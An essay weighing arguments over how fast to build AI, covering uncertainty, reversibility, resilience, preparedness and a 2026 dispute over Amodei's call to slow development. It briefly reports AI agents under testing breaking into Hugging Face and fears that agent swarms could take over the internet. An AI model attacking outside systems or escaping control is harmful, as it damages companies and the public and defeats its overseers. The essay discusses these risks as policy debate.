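Cowen's reasons for hurrying are also forecasts, because he predicts that China would build AI if America waited, that governments would not cooperate, and that AI would help with other dangers. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of radical technologies, he can't be confident that hurrying would turn out better than waiting. Mowshowitz used numbers he did not endorse to show what the argument about China would need. If building AI quickly in America had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and leaving it to China had a 75 per cent chance, America might have to go ahead, but it should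 do so knowing that the risk was 50 per cent.

Cowen's forecast that no form of cooperation would be available already looks less certain than it did in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of an agreement on how fast to build AI, but it would be a form of cooperation.

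### Uncertainty is not safety

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and tested three on an imaginary case in which astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would relax because they didn't know what the ship was going to do.

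Cowen might mean that people should assume a low risk until they have strong evidence of a high one, because very few things could kill humanity. Alexander replies that there is no record of earlier starships, or of earlier machines more intelligent than people, from which to take a base rate. Using a rate from past inventions only reopens the dispute over which reference class AI belongs in.

Cowen may instead regard extinction as one outcome among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium for their reactor. They might be long dead, or interested only in Venus. Alexander points out that the outcomes on such a list need not be equally specific or likely. Someone who treated them as equally likely would give extinction a 1 per cent chance if it were one of a hundred outcomes. Adding another hundred harmless outcomes would halve that figure, although nothing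 about the ship would have changed.

Or Cowen might be treating the danger as zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done the research, so there was no evidence that it couldn't either. Cowen calls extinction from AI a "distant possibility", and Alexander asks whether that means 1 per cent or something closer to his own estimate of 33 per cent.

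Alexander's criticism of the inference is sound, but he then proposes a rule that fails for a reason he has just given. The rule is that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" But someone could be totally uncertain about each of three statements about AI: that it will kill everyone, that it will leave people alive but worse off, and that it will leave them better off. Under the rule, the three probabilities would add up to 150 per cent, which is impossible because no two of the statements can be true together.

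Giving each of the three outcomes a probability of a third would make them add up to one, but the probabilities would still depend on how the forecaster had divided the outcomes. Splitting "better off" into "slightly better off" and "much better off" would make four outcomes and lower the chance of extinction from a third to a quarter.

Quantities cause the same trouble. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI's abilities double every one to four years. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that it is under two years. The same range can be expressed as a rate of between a quarter of a doubling and one doubling a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, there is a two-in-three chance that the rate is above half a doubling a year, which is the same as a doubling time under two years.

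The 50 per cent rule works for bloxors because nobody knows what the words mean, so there are no possibilities to divide. People know something about extinction and how engineers build AI, and Alexander used such knowledge to reach 33 per cent. His criticism of Cowen requires only that a low estimate needs reasons just as a high one does, so it doesn't depend on the rule.

Mowshowitz went further and argued that true agnosticism would be alarming. He thinks the Earth suits people because they have shaped it without a more intelligent rival working against them. Since most ways of arranging the world would be useless to people, he sees no reason to expect a good result once something else is in charge. But developers don't choose among those arrangements at random, just as they don't choose a model's goals at random. Mowshowitz would need evidence that AI's designers will have little influence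 over the result, and being agnostic about the result doesn't provide that evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not rely on such probabilities at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for catastrophe from AI, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

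This is a serious objection to writing 33 per cent into a law, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to go ahead. It can ask how high the risk would have to be to change its decision. Suppose going ahead gains 10 if things turn out well and loses 20 if they turn out badly, while not going ahead gains and loses nothing. Going ahead is then worthwhile if the chance of the bad outcome is below one in three. An official who is sure that the chance is under 20 per cent can make the decision without a more precise estimate.

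If the bad outcome is extinction and counts as a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Alexander's estimate is far above this, and so is the 5 to 10 per cent that he reports as the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers. Anyone who wants to go ahead would have to show that those estimates are much too high, that the gains are larger, or that refusing would also be dangerous. Cowen tries to show the last of these with his argument about China.

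### Keeping the choice reversible

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

One of Collingridge's examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust, and road builders could deal with it with tar. By the time the larger problems were obvious, millions of people lived in places where they could hardly work or shop without driving.

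Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He thought people should choose options that would be easy to correct, and keep looking for signs of mistakes. For example, a planner unsure how much electricity people will need can build several small power stations instead of one huge one, and stop when there are enough.

His dilemma is only a tendency. Early control can be hard even when people know about the danger. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and American doctors warned in 1925 that it could poison the public, but the United States did not fully ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Late control can also be fairly quick. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. It helped that few companies made the gases and that substitutes were being developed.

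The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why keeping a choice open can be valuable. If people expect to learn more later about a decision they can't undo, waiting may be better, even when going ahead looks better than never doing so. If the bad outcome in the earlier gamble has a 30 per cent chance, going ahead at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Now suppose that research could first reveal which outcome to expect, but would reduce the total value by 1 whatever it found. Society could then go ahead only if the news was good, so learning first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

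Real research is sometimes wrong. If it gives the right answer with probability *a* under either outcome, learning first is worth 7*a* − 6(1 − *a*) − 1. At 80 per cent accuracy, this is 3.4. Below about 62 per cent, learning first is worth less than going ahead at once.

The advantage disappears if people can learn what they need to know only from deployment. A delay then lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals nothing, so society faces the same gamble, now worth 0.

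Some faults do appear only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection.

Society could also learn from a small deployment. If a trial at a tenth of full scale gains 1 or loses 2, and shows what full deployment would do, starting small is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2, or 6.4. This is the usual argument for testing a drug on a few patients first. A small trial works less well for compounding consequences, because some of them don't appear at that scale. A few hundred cars in a city cause no traffic jams, so a trial in 1896 would have supported the mistaken forecast that cars would relieve congestion.

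Delay also looks worse if a rival goes ahead anyway. Suppose the rival takes all of the gain, but everyone suffers the loss. Someone who gives up 1 to wait can then expect −7, compared with 1 for going ahead. Cowen's advice gives the better result here, but only on the assumption that the rival will not wait and that nothing learned during the delay would make the rival's technology safer. If both sides agree to wait, the plan is worth 6 again.

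### Resilience and slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of Cowen's doubt about predicting the long run. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet and that people can stay in control of it. They expect its economic effects to take decades.

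Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, partly because people take time to change how they work. They cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now two years old. They also expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators will want proof that a system is reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice many of the harms and respond before AI is used everywhere.

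They therefore want governments to build resilience, which means acting beforehand so that a shock does less damage. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, rules for reporting accidents, and more technical expertise in government. These measures would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be normal. In the earlier example, limiting the loss to 5 instead of 20 would make going ahead worth 5.5, nearly as much as learning first, though this figure leaves out the cost of the defences.

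Resilience can't help if a catastrophe kills everyone, and some of the measures meant to build resilience would make such a catastrophe more likely if AI became uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and the release of models that anyone can download, partly because a fault in a single dominant model could affect everyone who uses it. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. But a developer can't recall a model once people all over the world have copies, so releasing one is the kind of decision that Collingridge's dilemma warns about.

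*AI is not normal technology* argues that slow diffusion would not make AI a normal technology. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but later depart from the pattern of earlier inventions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is another problem for the view that AI is a normal technology, which holds that risks will come mainly from deployment. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into the company, so hospitals and regulators could not have protected anyone by adopting them slowly.

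Narayanan and Kapoor also provide an argument for delay, though they don't use it. They distinguish risks that further study could show to be zero from risks that depend on events nobody can know yet, such as nuclear war. An example of the first kind is the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor also put a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals in the first kind. If research can settle whether that danger exists, it is worth doing before the danger could arrive. They support the research but oppose restricting who can build advanced AI, partly because they think such limits would be very hard to enforce.

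### Preparing for kinds of event

A town can pay for a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes a similar approach, listing kinds of challenge that advanced AI could bring, including new weapons, a small group seizing power, disputes over resources in space, and questions about the rights of digital minds.

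MacAskill and Moorhouse think there will be little time to respond once AI can do research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the work AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. If human and AI research effort were equal and could be added together, the total would be about 13 times as large a year later. They expect this to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, although they think fields that depend on slow experiments will speed up less.

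To show why that would be difficult, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima comes less than a year after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. The people in charge would still think and talk at the usual speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

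Some preparations could wait until AI systems can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that others can't, because the challenge may arrive before trustworthy AI does, or because the solution will no longer be available by then. Agreements to share power can't wait for the second reason. If two countries each think they have an even chance of dominating the other, both may accept a promise to share. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to make that promise. Slow institutions also need to start early, since a parliament that takes five years to pass a law would act too late if it waited for the crisis to begin.

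They therefore want governments to act now to prevent extreme concentrations of power, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They also want competent and accountable people in charge of the most powerful AI. They want officials to remove rules that needlessly keep advanced AI out of government, lawyers to start work on digital minds and on property in space, and developers to build tools that help people make decisions together. They also want more people to learn about the possible challenges before having to respond to them.

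A list of kinds of event is still a forecast, and it may omit the worst problem. Early rules can also fit the future badly. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and stopped countries from claiming the moon. No country is known to have broken the ban, but the treaty left unclear whether a company could own minerals it mined there. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a similar problem with AI. A law that calls every use of AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk" would treat a program that reads scanned forms like one that decides who gets a job.

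Better decision-making and more expertise in government are safer choices, because they would also help with problems nobody has listed. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend more technical expertise, although they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Spreading access to AI is a harder choice, because it would make a seizure of power less likely but give more people the chance to build something they couldn't control.

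### The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents could do. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

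His argument depends on what people could learn during a delay. He thought the pause others called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists some of the work he has in mind, including studying what happens inside models and testing them for longer.

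In terms of the earlier example, Amodei thinks research would have taught people almost nothing in 2023 but would teach them a lot now. Amodei's warning looks at most a year ahead, and Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly, so Cowen's doubts about the long run don't count against Amodei's view. A better objection is that lessons from today's models may not apply to much stronger ones. Research that gives false confidence is worse than none, as the calculation with *a* shows.

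In his November essay, Amodei argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He is surely right that care can change the risk. But he also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is a forecast about systems nobody has built. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, Amodei can't know that the right choices would make the risks very small. He uses this forecast to support his view that pausing AI is undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

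Most opponents of the slowdown don't appeal to unpredictability. *Roundup #88* (Smith, 2026) says the Trump administration worries about economic growth. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants stronger regulation but doesn't trust the head of a leading AI company to design it. *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* (Devor) reports that even Sam Altman, who supported Amodei, told OpenAI's staff he feared competitors would not coordinate.

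Cowen appeals to the limits of foresight when he challenges people who expect disaster to bet on it. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people worried about AI have mostly advised him to bet on rising share prices, for example by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and think it might also kill everyone. Suppose an investor gives a 70 per cent chance that share prices triple and a 30 per cent chance that everybody dies without warning. She should buy shares, because prices triple in every future in which she can spend the money. Her investments would look the same as those of someone who thought AI was safe.

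Cowen also doubts that Amodei's proposal would slow AI down. According to *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c'è la sfida*, an article in the Italian newspaper Domani, he calls it a brief, apparent pause before a later acceleration. He sits on Anthropic's council of economic advisers, so he knows the company better than most critics do. But this is another forecast of AI's path, and the pause could be useful even if he is right. If developers learn during the pause how to stop agents from attacking outside companies, they can use that knowledge when they speed up again.
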